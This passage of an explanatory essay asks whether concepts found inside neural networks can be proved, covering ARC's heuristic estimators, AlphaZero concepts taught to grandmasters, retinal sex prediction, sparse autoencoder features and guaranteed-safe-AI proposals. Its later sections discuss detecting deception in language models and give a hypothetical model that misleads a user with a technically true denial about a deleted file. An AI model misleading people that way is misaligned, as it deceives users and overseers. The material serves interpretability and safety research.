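The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit that funded the work of Gross and colleagues, thinks proof is the wrong long-term goal. In *Formal verification, heuristic explanations and surprise accounting*, it calls provable guarantees for large neural networks "unworkable". A true statement about a network may have no short proof. For example, if thousands of errors happen to cancel out, the only proof may be to check every input, which is impossible for a language model.

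ARC wants to use heuristic arguments instead. *Formalizing the presumption of independence* (Paul Christiano, Eric Neyman and Mark Xu, 2022) describes a type of reasoning that mathematicians already use informally. They assume that quantities are unrelated until someone points out a connection, and then correct their estimate.

For example, we can estimate how often n and n + 2 are both prime when n is near one million. About 1 in 13.8 numbers of that size is prime, so if the primality of n and n + 2 were independent, both would be prime about 0.52% of the time. But if n is odd, so is n + 2, which doubles the estimate to 1.05%. Accounting for divisibility by 3 lowers it to 0.79%, and divisibility by 5 lowers it to 0.74%. Continuing with larger primes gives about 0.69%, which agrees well with actual counts, but none of these steps proves anything about how many such pairs exist.

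ARC hopes to build a heuristic estimator, a program that does for such arguments what a proof checker does for proofs. It would take an exactly defined quantity, such as a network's accuracy, and a list of arguments, and return the best estimate based on them. According to *Research update towards a law of iterated expectations*, if the arguments proved that the quantity lies between two limits, the estimate would have to lie between them too. In the example with 10,000 small errors, an estimator could assume that the signs are unrelated and estimate that the total is around 1 in size, not 100. Gross and colleagues suggest the same change as a possible way around their problem.

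In *Competing with sampling* (2025), ARC adopted the more concrete goal of predicting a network's behavior from its weights more efficiently than by running it on random inputs. This would matter most for rare failures, because if a network fails on one input in a billion, a million random tests will probably find no failures. In the talk *Low probability estimation*, Jacob Hilton explains ARC's working conjecture that whenever random sampling can estimate a quantity, some method that uses the network's structure can do at least as well.

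In 2026 ARC reported success with wide networks whose weights are random. *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* describes its algorithm, which estimates properties of the networks' behavior directly from their weights. Trained networks are harder because training can produce structure that someone must find first. In January 2026 ARC released *AlgZoo*, a collection of small trained networks for others to study. The largest network that ARC believes it more or less fully understands has 32 parameters. ARC would consider just matching random sampling on a network with 432 parameters a major breakthrough. Heuristic arguments have therefore not yet worked on larger trained networks than compact proofs have.

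A proved bound stays true whatever anyone discovers later, but one new argument can change a heuristic estimate a lot, as the odd numbers did in the example about primes. The estimate also depends on which arguments people supply, so someone could mislead others by leaving some out. As of 2022, Christiano and colleagues knew of no estimator that met all their requirements, so there was no agreed equivalent of Lean for checking heuristic arguments.

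The first knot conjecture shows how this could go wrong. Anyone who presumed that the twists in a knot were unrelated would have missed how their errors added up until someone noticed the pattern. A similar hidden pattern in a network could cause a rare but serious failure, which is what ARC wants to predict.

### Does a proved bound confirm the explanation?

A verifier's result is a theorem about the network's accuracy, not about the explanation. Checking every input proves the highest possible bound on accuracy without any explanation, so a high bound is evidence for an explanation only if the proof is also much shorter than checking every input.

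A high bound that a verifier proves with little computation is much better evidence than the experiments in which researchers changed parts of the networks. Wu and colleagues built an idealized network from their explanation. In the successful cases, they proved that the real network was close enough to the idealized one to give the same answer for nearly every pair of inputs. The explanation therefore captures enough of the calculation to account for nearly all the right answers.

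A short proof doesn't show that an explanation is the only correct one. Méloux and colleagues found that several algorithms can pass causal tests as explanations of the same network, and two explanations could likewise both lead to short proofs. A verifier also tests only the parts of an explanation that someone has turned into a calculation. Gross and colleagues, for example, could have added a false claim about why their networks learned to prefer larger numbers without changing any of their bounds.

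A low bound is weaker evidence against an explanation than a high bound is for one. The coset account scored zero, yet Wu and colleagues agree that its description of the neurons is correct but incomplete. They admit that some of their worst-case assumptions may have been stricter than necessary. They also wrote the verifiers for both their own account and the coset account, whose supporters might have found a better way to turn it into a proof.

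The result also depends on what the researchers choose to measure. Wu and colleagues tried to adapt their verifier to bound the loss, which reflects how strongly the network favors the right answer. They got no meaningful bound, although the same explanation had been enough to prove near-perfect accuracy for many of the networks. They think better proof techniques might solve this, so the failure may come from the verifier's limits rather than a gap in the explanation.

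## Chess concepts taken from AlphaZero

When researchers took new chess concepts out of the program AlphaZero and taught them to four grandmasters, they judged the concepts by whether a student could learn them. Unlike researchers working with ideas about knots, they had no statement to prove, even though chess has exact rules. With perfect play by both sides, every position is a win for White, a win for Black or a draw, so a claim such as "this move wins" is true or false even when nobody knows which.

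DeepMind's AlphaZero learned chess by playing against itself. Its neural network takes a position and returns a probability for each move and an estimate of the result. A search procedure uses these numbers to explore possible continuations and choose a move. In *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero*, McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2022) found that the network had developed many familiar human concepts without seeing a human game. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues then looked for unfamiliar concepts. They released their work as a preprint, *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (2023), and later published it in a journal as *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* (2025).

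### A concept as a direction

Each layer of the network turns a position into a list of activations, 16,384 of them in layer 19. Schut and colleagues represent a concept as a list of weights of the same length. Multiplying each activation by its weight and adding up the results gives the position a score for the concept. The weights define a direction in the space of activations, and the score measures how far the position lies along it.

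To find a direction, the researchers compared the line of play that AlphaZero chose with one that it rejected during its search. They looked for a list of weights that scores the chosen line at least as high as the rejected one at every step, or at least as low if the plan is to avoid something. Among such lists, they preferred the one with the smallest total size, which makes most of the weights zero.

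Suppose there were only three activations. Along the chosen line, they are (3, 1, 2) and then (4, 0, 2). Along the rejected line, they are (1, 1, 2) and then (2, 3, 2). The weights (1, 0, 0) give scores of 3 and 4 for the chosen line and 1 and 2 for the rejected line. The weights (1, −1, 0) would also separate the lines, but they use two activations where one is enough.

With thousands of activations and only a few comparisons, some direction will nearly always separate two lines of play by chance. The researchers therefore added rejected lines that branch off at later moves. They also started from positions in which two versions of AlphaZero preferred different moves. The stronger version was rated 75 points higher, which corresponds to a score of about 61% against the weaker one, so its different choices probably reflected something it had learned late in training.

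### Filtering for teachability and novelty

Most of the directions were still useless or familiar, and two filters removed them.

The researchers first filtered the candidates by teachability. For each direction, they collected more positions, called prototypes, in which the same comparisons held. The student was an earlier version of AlphaZero whose preferred move matched the final version's in fewer than 20% of the prototypes. They trained the student to copy the final version's move probabilities on some of the prototypes and tested it on the rest. This filter eliminated 97.6% of the candidates. For the concepts that Schut and colleagues show in detail, 50 passes through a small set of prototypes taught the student as much about those positions as 10,000 to 250,000 steps of ordinary training.

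The second filter tested for novelty. The researchers ran positions from AlphaZero's games and from grandmasters' games through the network, then tried to rebuild each direction from the main patterns in each set of activations. They kept a direction only if the patterns from AlphaZero's games always gave the closer match. This removed 27.1% of the remaining candidates, so fewer than 2% of all candidates passed both filters.

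This measures novelty against a sample of games, and people may know ideas they rarely get to play. The two sets of games also overlapped heavily. In layer 19, the activations from AlphaZero's games varied in 8,269 independent directions and those from human games in 7,857. Schut and colleagues say that the elements of one concept were already known separately, and that combining them was what was surprising.

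### Teaching four grandmasters

The four grandmasters had all held world championship titles. Each worked on three or four concepts, with four puzzles per concept in each phase:

1. They solved a first set of puzzles.
2. They studied AlphaZero's solutions to the same puzzles.
3. They solved a new set drawn from the same concepts.

Nobody told the grandmasters which puzzles belonged together or what the concepts were. According to the preprint by Schut and colleagues, they worked at home, with two hours for each set of puzzles and one hour for the solutions. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move.

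| Grandmaster | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |
| Total | 13 of 52 | 24 of 51 |

Every grandmaster improved, and the overall success rate rose from 25% to 47%. But each of the 13 concepts was given to only one grandmaster, so the evidence for any single concept comes from about eight puzzles. Scores rose for eight concepts, stayed the same for three and fell for two. If rises and falls were equally likely, at least eight of the ten changes would be rises about 5% of the time.

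The study also had no comparison group. The second set of puzzles may have been easier for some concepts. Schut and colleagues acknowledge that seeing AlphaZero's solutions may simply have prompted the players to look for stranger moves, though they think such experienced players are less susceptible to this. A second group that studied AlphaZero's solutions to unrelated puzzles would have helped separate this effect from learning a concept.

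The researchers call the experiment a proof of concept, but later papers can describe it less carefully. For example, *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer* (2026) cites the study as having identified "machine-specific concepts transferable to humans".

### A proved win and a good plan

White has a king on c5 and a queen on h7, Black has only a king on c8, and it is White's move. After White moves the king to c6, Black has only two legal moves. If the black king goes to b8, the queen gives checkmate on b7, and if it goes to d8, the queen gives checkmate on d7, which completes the proof that White wins.

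An endgame tablebase contains results like this for every position with a given set of pieces. The program that builds it starts from all the checkmates and works backward. It marks the positions in which one side can move to a checkmate, then those in which every move by the other side leads to a marked position, and so on. Any position still unmarked at the end is a draw. Complete tablebases exist for up to seven pieces, counting the kings, and cover more than 400 trillion positions.

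In one puzzle from the AlphaZero study, White's queen and rooks are well placed to attack an exposed king, and most players would continue the attack by capturing a pawn with a rook. AlphaZero instead retreated the queen to c1 so that it could move its pieces to the other side of the board. Schut and colleagues call this the only plan that maintains White's advantage, and describe the concept roughly as maneuvers that span the whole board.

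With perfect play, every chess position is a win, a draw or a loss, whereas an "advantage" is AlphaZero's estimate of how the game will go. Both moves might lead to a draw with perfect play, in which case neither is better according to the rules. "The queen retreat wins" would be an exact claim, but proving it would require an answer to every possible defence, and the board has far too many pieces for a tablebase. The researchers had removed by hand any puzzles that tablebases already solved, so they tested the concepts only where no exact answer was available.

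Even a proof that the retreat wins would settle just one position. Proving something about the concept would require a rule for when it applies and what follows when it does, and nobody has written one. The concept exists only as a direction in one network's activations and a collection of examples, and the method produces no written description of it.

One could use the direction itself to make an exact claim that whenever AlphaZero's chosen line scores higher on it than the rejected line, the chosen line leads to a better result with perfect play. This claim would cover only one network and its search, and a single mistake by AlphaZero in such a position would refute it. Outsiders also cannot calculate the scores, because DeepMind has not released AlphaZero's code.

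Tablebases have the opposite limitation, because they give the answer without an idea. In one seven-piece ending, the stronger side needs 517 moves to force the first capture. The chess writer Tim Krabbé remarked of an earlier set of very long wins that a grandmaster understands the moves no better than a beginner. (Many tournament games would end in a draw long before then, since a player can claim one after fifty moves without a capture or pawn move. So even "White wins" needs a precise definition.)

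Tablebases can still test a concept that people have stated clearly. In 1851 Josef Kling and Bernhard Horwitz proposed that a lone knight could hold out against two bishops with a fortress, a defensive arrangement that the stronger side cannot break. Tablebases later showed that the bishops generally win, in up to 78 moves. Players also use the "rule of the square" to judge whether a king can catch a pawn running to promote. A program could compare this rule with the tablebase for every position with two kings and a pawn, and list the exceptions, such as positions where the pawn's own king blocks it.

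### Chess ideas written as exact rules

In *Explaining Chess and Go with Discovered Motifs*, Press and Golubev (2026) had language models write chess ideas as short programs that return true or false for any position. These programs provide the kind of rule that AlphaZero's concepts lack, but they don't lead to theorems.

One rule is "the player to move is ahead in material", meaning that the player's pieces are worth more in total. It was true in 61.5% of 100,000 positions that the chess engine Stockfish rated clearly good for that player, and in 5.5% of 100,000 that it rated clearly bad. So the rule is exact and useful, but the general claim "whoever is ahead in material wins" is false. The results support only a claim about frequencies, which Press and Golubev measured against Stockfish's ratings because nobody knows the positions' true values.

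They also tested whether such rules can explain why one move is better than another. A good rule should be true in positions where the better move's advantage lasts, and false both after a weaker first move and in similar positions where the player began correctly but later lost the advantage. They tested each rule on eight unseen positions of each of these three kinds and recorded the lowest of the three accuracies. A rule such as "Black has a pawn on d6" could fit every example the language model had seen and still fail, because the pawn remained on d6 after the advantage had gone.

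Anthropic's model Fable 5 averaged 3.1% when asked directly for rules. It averaged 29.6%, the best result in the study, when it chose from a library of rules that had already passed a test on the 200,000 positions. The measure is strict, since a rule that is true in all 24 positions scores zero. But tossing a coin for each position would average about 35%, so most of the rules must have failed badly on at least one of the three kinds.

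Fifteen titled players compared pairs of explanations and preferred the one with the higher score 60.8% of the time, with a margin of error that just includes 50%. When two players judged the same pair, they agreed only 63% of the time. Expert opinion is thus a noisy check on chess explanations, even when they use familiar terms. Press and Golubev add that their score does not measure whether a rule matches the engine's internal reasoning.

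### Is teachability a familiarity-free test?

Teachability seems to be a test that doesn't depend on anyone having known the concept before. The student network had no human vocabulary, and the grandmasters could improve without a name for what they were learning.

But a student can pass without learning the concept. Suppose a quiet queen move happens to solve most of the puzzles for one concept. A grandmaster who notices this will try quiet queen moves first and do better on the new puzzles, which come from the same collection. AlphaZero might choose those moves for a different reason, perhaps to protect a pawn that comes under attack six moves later. The grandmaster could get the same score by learning either the habit or the concept. To tell which one the grandmaster learned, the researchers would need puzzles in which the two lead to different moves, much like the near misses that Press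 and Golubev used.

The student network's results are open to a similar doubt. Training on a concept's prototypes also improved the network's choices in random positions from AlphaZero's games, and by more than training on random positions did. The prototypes may have improved its chess in general, in which case some of the gain had little to do with the particular concept.

Successful teaching also does not show that AlphaZero uses the direction. In their preprint, Schut and colleagues tested for a causal effect by amplifying a direction inside the network, but only for themes that people had already labelled.

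The test used AlphaZero's moves as the answer key, so if AlphaZero misjudged a certain type of position, a student who learned the same misjudgement would score higher. A proof would not have this problem, because it would have to show that the move wins. The test could also miss real concepts, since the five on which the grandmasters did not improve might have needed more than an hour of study.

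All the puzzles came from standard chess, so the results may not extend to unusual positions. In *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*, Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues (2025) studied a different network that plays at grandmaster level. They detected human concepts, such as control of the center, with up to 85% accuracy in its early layers but only 50–65% in its deeper ones. This fits the idea that strong networks develop their own concepts. They also report that the network's strength fell to near amateur level in Chess960, which shuffles the pieces' starting squares. A concept taken from such a network might therefore be partly specific to the usual starting position.

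People can also learn from a machine without anyone isolating a concept first. Cerioli, Servedio and colleagues (2026), in *AI Teaches Humans to Handle Complexity in the Game of Go*, measured how strongly the contests in different parts of a Go board depend on one another. In professional games, this dependence stayed fairly level from 1980 to 2007, began to rise after 2008 and peaked in 2016–2019, just after DeepMind's AlphaGo beat a top professional. Professionals now play more like the engines they train with. AlphaGo cannot explain all of the rise, which began before it existed. The measurements also don't identify which ideas the players took from the machines.

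## Why most concepts inside models have no statement to prove

Most networks work with photographs, speech or ordinary language, which, unlike chess, have no exact rules. A network that can tell a man's retina from a woman's has learned a real pattern, but no theorem could establish that the pattern holds in people. A feature inside a language model may seem to track deception, but no theorem could establish that it does, and it is harder to say whether this pattern is real than in the retina example.

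### Four conditions for a proof

A proof about a concept needs four things:

1. Objects with exact definitions, such as knots, permutations or chess positions.
2. A rule that says when the concept applies. Anyone who knows a knot's λ and μ can compute its natural slope.
3. A claim whose truth follows from the definitions, so that no fact about the world could change it. Nobody had to examine any real string to prove the knot theorem.
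4. A proof short enough for someone to find.

The BBDVW conjecture lacks only a proof, which someone could find at any time, as happened with combinatorial invariance. Nobody has written down a rule for AlphaZero's concepts, but somebody still might. But a claim that depends on what people's eyes are like cannot be proved mathematically.

Everything inside a computer has an exact definition. A photograph is a grid of numbers, a prompt is a list of symbols, and a trained network is a fixed function. So when a concept inside a network fails these conditions, it is usually because the concept refers to something outside the computer, such as a patient or a lie.

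### Sex from a photograph of the retina

A fundus photograph shows the back of the eye, including the blood vessels of the retina, the optic disc (where the optic nerve leaves the eye), and the fovea (the small pit that gives the sharpest vision). Doctors have examined retinas since the mid-1800s without learning to tell a man's retina from a woman's.

Google researchers trained networks on retinal photographs from 284,335 patients. *Predicting Cardiovascular Risk Factors from Retinal Fundus Photographs using Deep Learning* (Poplin, Varadarajan and colleagues, 2017; journal version 2018) reports that the networks could predict age, blood pressure and smoking to varying degrees, and sex with an AUC of 0.97. The AUC, or "area under the curve", is the probability that the network gives a randomly chosen man's photograph a higher score for "male" than a randomly chosen woman's, so 0.5 is guessing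 and 1 is perfect.

The researchers measured this on 12,026 patients from UK Biobank, a British health study, and 999 from EyePACS, an American screening service for diabetic eye disease. They had kept these patients' photographs out of training. The AUC was 0.97 in both groups, although 90% of the British patients were white and most did not have diabetes, while most of the American patients were Hispanic and diabetic.

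But both groups came from the same sources as the training data, and Dieck, Ibarra and colleagues (2020), in *Factors in Color Fundus Photographs That Can Be Used by Humans*, noted that nobody had yet replicated the result. Korot, Pontikos and colleagues (2021), a team of doctors, replicated it in *Predicting sex from retinal fundus photographs using automated deep learning*, using an automated tool that requires no programming. They trained a network on UK Biobank photographs and tested it on 728 patients from a later period of the study. It reached an AUC of 0.93 and an accuracy of 86.5%.

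They also tested the network on 252 patients from Moorfields Eye Hospital in London, which used a different camera. Accuracy fell to 78.6%, mostly because of diseased eyes. The network was right for 85.4% of patients with a healthy fovea and 69.4% of those with foveal disease. So the pattern held at a new hospital, but it was much weaker in eyes with foveal disease, which were rare in the training data.

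### What later work found about the cue

Poplin and colleagues made heat maps of the areas that influenced the prediction. Eye doctors who inspected 100 of these maps found the optic disc highlighted in 78% and blood vessels in 71%. The maps came from smaller, less accurate networks that the team had trained separately, so they are only indirect evidence about the networks that scored 0.97. A heat map also shows only where a cue might be, not whether the vessels matter because of their number, width or color.

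Delavari, Ozturan and colleagues (2023), in *Artificial intelligence, explainability, and the scientific method*, used heat maps only as a source of ideas. Their procedure resembles the loop from data to theorem, with statistical tests in place of a proof:

1. They trained a network on 3,306 photographs of healthy eyes.
2. They studied heat maps, along with photographs altered to raise the network's score for one sex, and wrote down 14 guesses about how male and female eyes differ.
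3. They measured these differences in 100 new photographs. Nine of the guesses passed.
4. They measured those nine in 400 more photographs, and five passed again.

In male eyes, the vessels had more branches, more nodes (the points where branches meet or end) and a greater total length. They also covered more of the upper outer quarter of the retina, and the area around the optic disc was darker.

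The last step was necessary. In the first 100 photographs, vessels covered 15.0% of the retina in men and 14.2% in women, a difference that chance would rarely produce. In the next 400, the figure was 14.5% for both. The five remaining differences are also uncertain, because the 400 photographs came from 297 patients, so some people were counted twice, and because two of the differences barely passed the test.

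All five are also small. Men averaged 349 nodes and women 333, but counts within each sex typically varied by about 55. If both sets of counts follow bell curves, the eye with more nodes would be the man's in about 58% of pairs of one man and one woman.

The researchers then taught the differences to 26 ophthalmologists in about 15 minutes. Before and after the training, the doctors looked at pairs of photographs and chose the man's. Their success rate is directly comparable with an AUC, which also measures success on such pairs:

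| Who or what chose | Pairs correct |
|---|---|
| Ophthalmologists before training | 52% |
| Number of nodes alone (calculated) | 58% |
| Ophthalmologists after training | 66% |
| The network of Delavari and colleagues, on two test sets | 66% and 73% |
| The network of Korot and colleagues | 93% |
| The networks of Poplin and colleagues | 97% |

The photographs differed between studies, so only the large gaps mean much. People with no medical background also improved from 52% to 66%, which suggests that the difficulty was in finding the cues, not seeing them. But the five differences account for only a small part of what the best networks learned.

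Yamashita, Asaoka and colleagues (2026) measured more features in *Association between fundus sex index and hypertension, diabetes mellitus, and smoking*. They combine 42 measurements of color, vessel angles and the shape of the optic disc to predict sex with 80.4% accuracy in people over 40. Women tend to have more oval optic discs and vessels closer to the fovea. They compare their result with an accuracy of 97% for AI, but that figure is the AUC. The network with an AUC of 0.93 had an accuracy of 86.5%, so the real gap in accuracy is probably smaller. Even so, they say that the features behind the networks' predictions remain elusive.

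There may be no single cue to a patient's sex in a retinal image. In *AI-Assisted identification of sex-specific patterns in diabetic retinopathy using retinal fundus images*, Delavari, Ozturan and colleagues (2025) trained networks on images of eyes with diabetic damage. The heat maps highlighted the area around the fovea in women, and the optic disc and outer vessels in men. In healthy eyes, the maps had highlighted much the same areas for both sexes. The networks that scored 0.97 on both healthy and diabetic patients could have combined many small differences that varied from eye to eye.

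### Why nobody can prove the retinal pattern

The claim about nodes meets some of the conditions for a proof. A photograph is an exact object, and a program can mark the vessels and count the nodes by a fixed rule. But the claim that men have more nodes than women on average does not follow from any definition. Eyes could have developed differently, and they do vary somewhat with age. The work that Yamashita and colleagues built on predicted sex with 77.9% accuracy for people in their twenties but only 63.2% for children of about eight.

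A mathematician can prove a conditional version of the claim. If the counts follow bell curves with the measured averages and spreads, then choosing the eye with more nodes succeeds in 58% of pairs. Lean could check that calculation, but only measurements can show whether the counts follow those curves.

*Explain the Black Box for the Sake of Science* (Mengaldo, 2024) describes the scientific method as identifying systematic rules that experimental evidence can validate. The retinal pattern passes that kind of test. The test also doesn't require anyone to recognize the pattern, because every photograph came with a record of the patient's sex, so the networks could be scored whether or not any doctor could see the difference.

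Such a test confirms that a signal exists but doesn't show where it comes from. In *Using generative AI to investigate medical imagery models and datasets*, Lang, Yaya-Stupp and colleagues (2023) trained a generator to redraw a medical photograph with one attribute changed, so that experts could see which changes affected a network's prediction. One of their networks predicted low hemoglobin, a sign of anemia, from photographs of the outer eye, and eye makeup turned out to affect its prediction. Testing new patients at the same clinics would probably have confirmed that pattern too. Makeup can't explain a pattern in the retina, but the example shows why testing at a different hospital tells us more than testing another thousand patients from the same one.

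As with the knots, the confirmed differences do not depend on the network that suggested them, because the final test measured the photographs directly. An earlier version of the study of healthy eyes, *Artificial intelligence as a gateway to scientific discovery* (2023), used a different type of network and reported the same five differences with the same effect sizes.

### How a sparse autoencoder produces features

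A language model turns text into long lists of activations, and a single activation rarely has one clear meaning. Many researchers think that a model represents each concept as a direction in the space of activations. If only a few concepts are present at a time, the model can have far more directions than activations. A sparse autoencoder is a second, smaller network that tries to recover these directions:

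1. Its encoder turns a list of activations into a much longer list of feature values, often 32 times as long. Most of the values are zero.
2. Its decoder has one direction for each feature. It multiplies each direction by the feature's value and adds up the results, which should come close to the original activations.
3. Training adjusts both parts to reduce a loss, which in the standard version is the squared error of the rebuilt activations plus a penalty proportional to the sum of the feature values.

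For example, suppose there are two activations, with values (3, 4), and three features with directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8). The activations equal 3 times the first direction plus 4 times the second, and they also equal 5 times the third. The feature values add up to 7 in the first version and 5 in the second, so the penalty on their sum favors the second, which has only one active feature.

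Researchers don't specify in advance what the autoencoder's features should mean. Instead, they collect passages in which a feature is active and ask a language model to describe what the passages have in common. They then score the description by how well it predicts where else the feature is active.

Paulo and Belrose (2025) write in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* that many researchers hope to list every feature in a model and use the list to check safety properties, such as "a model will never lie". They point out that this seems to assume each network has one objective list of features for an autoencoder to find.

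### Different runs give different features

Training an autoencoder starts from random weights, so researchers can repeat it with different starting weights and compare the results. Paulo and Belrose paired the features from two runs and counted a pair as shared if the angle between the two features' directions was less than about 45 degrees. For autoencoders with 131,000 features, trained on the language model Llama 3 8B, only 30% of the features were shared.

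Even with nine runs on a smaller model, about 35% of the features in a typical run appeared in none of the other eight. Some of these features had convincing descriptions. One was active on abbreviated country names in citations of United States Supreme Court cases, and its description scored 0.865 out of 1. Its closest match in another run was active on short strings of letters inside longer words.

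An older type of autoencoder was more stable, but the overlap was lower for larger autoencoders and for the largest model tested. That trend is discouraging for anyone who wants to use the method on current language models, which are far larger than Llama 3 8B.

Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) report more favorable results in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*. They trained 96 autoencoders on GPT-2 and found that a feature reappeared in another run about 75% of the time on average, but most features reappeared either nearly always or almost never. The unstable ones mostly responded to details such as punctuation and word fragments, and removing them barely harmed the model's predictions.

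They also found that the unstable features from different runs lie in roughly the same region of the activation space, even though their directions differ. Suppose a model represents some quantity as a position on a circle. One run might describe it with three directions at 0, 120 and 240 degrees, and another with three at 60, 180 and 300 degrees. Either set can describe every point on the circle, but each direction is 60 degrees from the nearest ones in the other run, so none would count as shared.

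Bhalla and others, cited by Gerasimov and colleagues, argue that a concept with several dimensions can have several equally valid sets of features. If so, there may be no single answer to which features the model "really" uses, and a claim about the whole circle would be more stable than a claim about any one direction. The small logic networks had the same ambiguity at the level of whole algorithms.

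This helps less with rare concepts. Removing a feature that is active in one passage out of 100,000 would hardly change the model's average performance, however much it mattered in that passage. Korznikov and colleagues saw a related problem in artificial data with 3,200 known features of very different frequencies. The autoencoders accounted for 71% of the variation in the activations, but they recovered almost only the most common features. The best design found just 43% of them. Deception is probably rare in most training text, so a feature for it could easily be missed.

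### Random networks have readable features too

In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) replaced the weights of several language models with random numbers. These networks had learned nothing, but in many settings the descriptions of their features scored about as well as those for the trained models. The random-combination control used on PatternMiner's autoencoder is a similar reason for caution.

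The scoring method does detect some failures. When the researchers fed a trained model random noise in place of each word, the scores fell to about chance. A random network that receives real text, however, still responds consistently to the word "lion", so an autoencoder can find a feature for that word. The description "the word lion" is then accurate, but it describes the text rather than anything the network has learned.

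In the later layers, features of trained models tended to respond to a wider range of words than those of random networks, which stayed tied to one or a few. A feature that tracked deception would presumably not depend on a single word, so these results do not rule out such a feature, but they make a readable label poor evidence for it. A feature labelled "deception" might respond to words such as "fraud" and "secret", and so be active on an honest news report about a swindler but inactive on a lie that contains no such words.

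### Could anyone prove that a feature tracks deception?

Suppose feature 5,012 is active in most passages where a model tells its user something false. A computer can check the claim "Feature 5,012 has a value above 0.8 on this prompt" because it is exact, unlike the claim "Feature 5,012 is active exactly when the model is deceiving the user." Deceiving someone means, roughly, trying to make them believe something you take to be false. To make the second claim exact, we would have to define what it means for a network to take something to be true and to try to do something, and there is no agreed definition of either.

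Evidence for a deception feature is harder to collect than evidence for the retinal pattern. Researchers knew the sex of every patient, so they could score the predictions without understanding them. For deception, they would need a reliable record of when a model was deceiving someone. They can instruct a model to lie and label the results, but a feature that detects those lies might miss lies the model tells without being told to. Without better labels, researchers have neither a proof for a deception feature nor a test as good as the one for the retinal pattern.

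### Proofs about a fixed list of inputs

One alternative is to prove something about the network's behavior instead of the concept. Any true, exact claim about a network's outputs on a fixed list of prompts can be proved, and the proof may just be a run of the network with rounding errors carefully controlled. The proof about quotation marks covered such a list. Compact proofs can cover every input, but so far mainly for tiny networks.

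An exactly defined concept can come close to honesty. Suppose each of 1,000 prompts states the color of a hidden card and asks the model to report it. A false report then has an exact definition, because the prompt contains the right answer. A computer can count the model's false reports and determine whether feature 5,012 is active for all of them and for none of the true reports. Differences between training runs don't matter here, because the claim is about one particular direction.

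The proof covers only those 1,000 prompts. With a vocabulary of 50,000 symbols, there are about 10⁹⁴ possible prompts of length 20, so nobody can check them all by running the network. The method can prove many useful claims about what a model does, but very few about what its features mean.

### Guaranteed safe AI

Another reply is to put the world into the statement, as with the bell curves for the retina. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024) describes a family of proposals for AI systems with three components:

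- A world model describes mathematically how the system and its surroundings behave.
- A safety specification states exactly what property the system should have.
- A verifier provides a quantitative guarantee that the system has this property in the world model.

Suppose an AI system controls the drain of a 100-litre water tank. In the world model, at most 5 litres flow in each minute, and the open drain removes 8. The system checks the level once a minute, and if the tank holds 90 litres or more, it opens the drain until the next check. The specification is that the tank never overflows.

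The proof has two cases. If the level is below 90 litres at one check, it is below 95 at the next. If the level is 90 or more, the drain is open and the level falls by at least 3 litres in the next minute. So a tank that starts below 90 litres never reaches 95. The proof doesn't depend on how the AI system works inside, as long as the system follows the rule about the drain. If the system is a neural network, someone also has to prove that it follows the rule.

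Critics answer that nothing proves the model fits the world. A tank with 89 litres overflows if a valve breaks and 20 litres flow in during one minute. The theorem is still true but no longer applies to that tank.

The proposals partly address this. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* asks for a world model that covers every future effect relevant to the specification and, where feasible, errs on the side of caution. The engineers could allow for 7 litres per minute even if they had never measured more than 5, and the tank would still stay below 97. This margin protects against an inaccurate measurement, but not against a broken valve that nobody thought to include in the model. The first knot conjecture failed for a similar reason.

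The critics are right that the gap remains, but the approach still turns a vague claim of safety into a list of assumptions that people can test one at a time. A sensor on the pipe could raise an alarm as soon as one of those assumptions fails. For machines with simple, well-understood physics, this greatly extends what can be proved. A language model that talks to people is a much harder case, because its world model would have to predict what people come to believe and the specification would need a definition of deception, which is still missing.

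### Translating informal ideas into Lean

Writing definitions and proofs by hand is slow, but AI agents can now do much of it, as they did for the classification of finite simple groups. A similar system could take a paragraph of informal reasoning about a network or a water tank and return a Lean statement with a proof. That would help most where an idea already has an exact meaning but no one has had time to write it out.

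With deception, the translator would have to choose a meaning. Here are two candidates:

- The model states something to which it internally assigns a probability below one half.
- The model says something because it will cause the user to believe a falsehood.

If a user asks for a story and the model writes a villain's lies, those lies count as deception under the first definition but not the second. If the model deleted a file yesterday and replies, "I haven't touched that file today," the sentence is true, so it counts as deception only under the second. Both definitions also contain phrases that need definitions of their own, such as "internally assigns" and "because".

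Choosing between such definitions is a harder form of the statement fidelity problem. Mathematicians can correct a wrong Lean statement about primes by comparing it with a meaning they all share, but people have no equally precise shared meaning of deception. Researchers could define the natural slope and hypercube decompositions in whatever way led to good theorems, whereas a definition of deception has to match something people already worry about. A more convenient definition could lead to a correct proof about the wrong thing.
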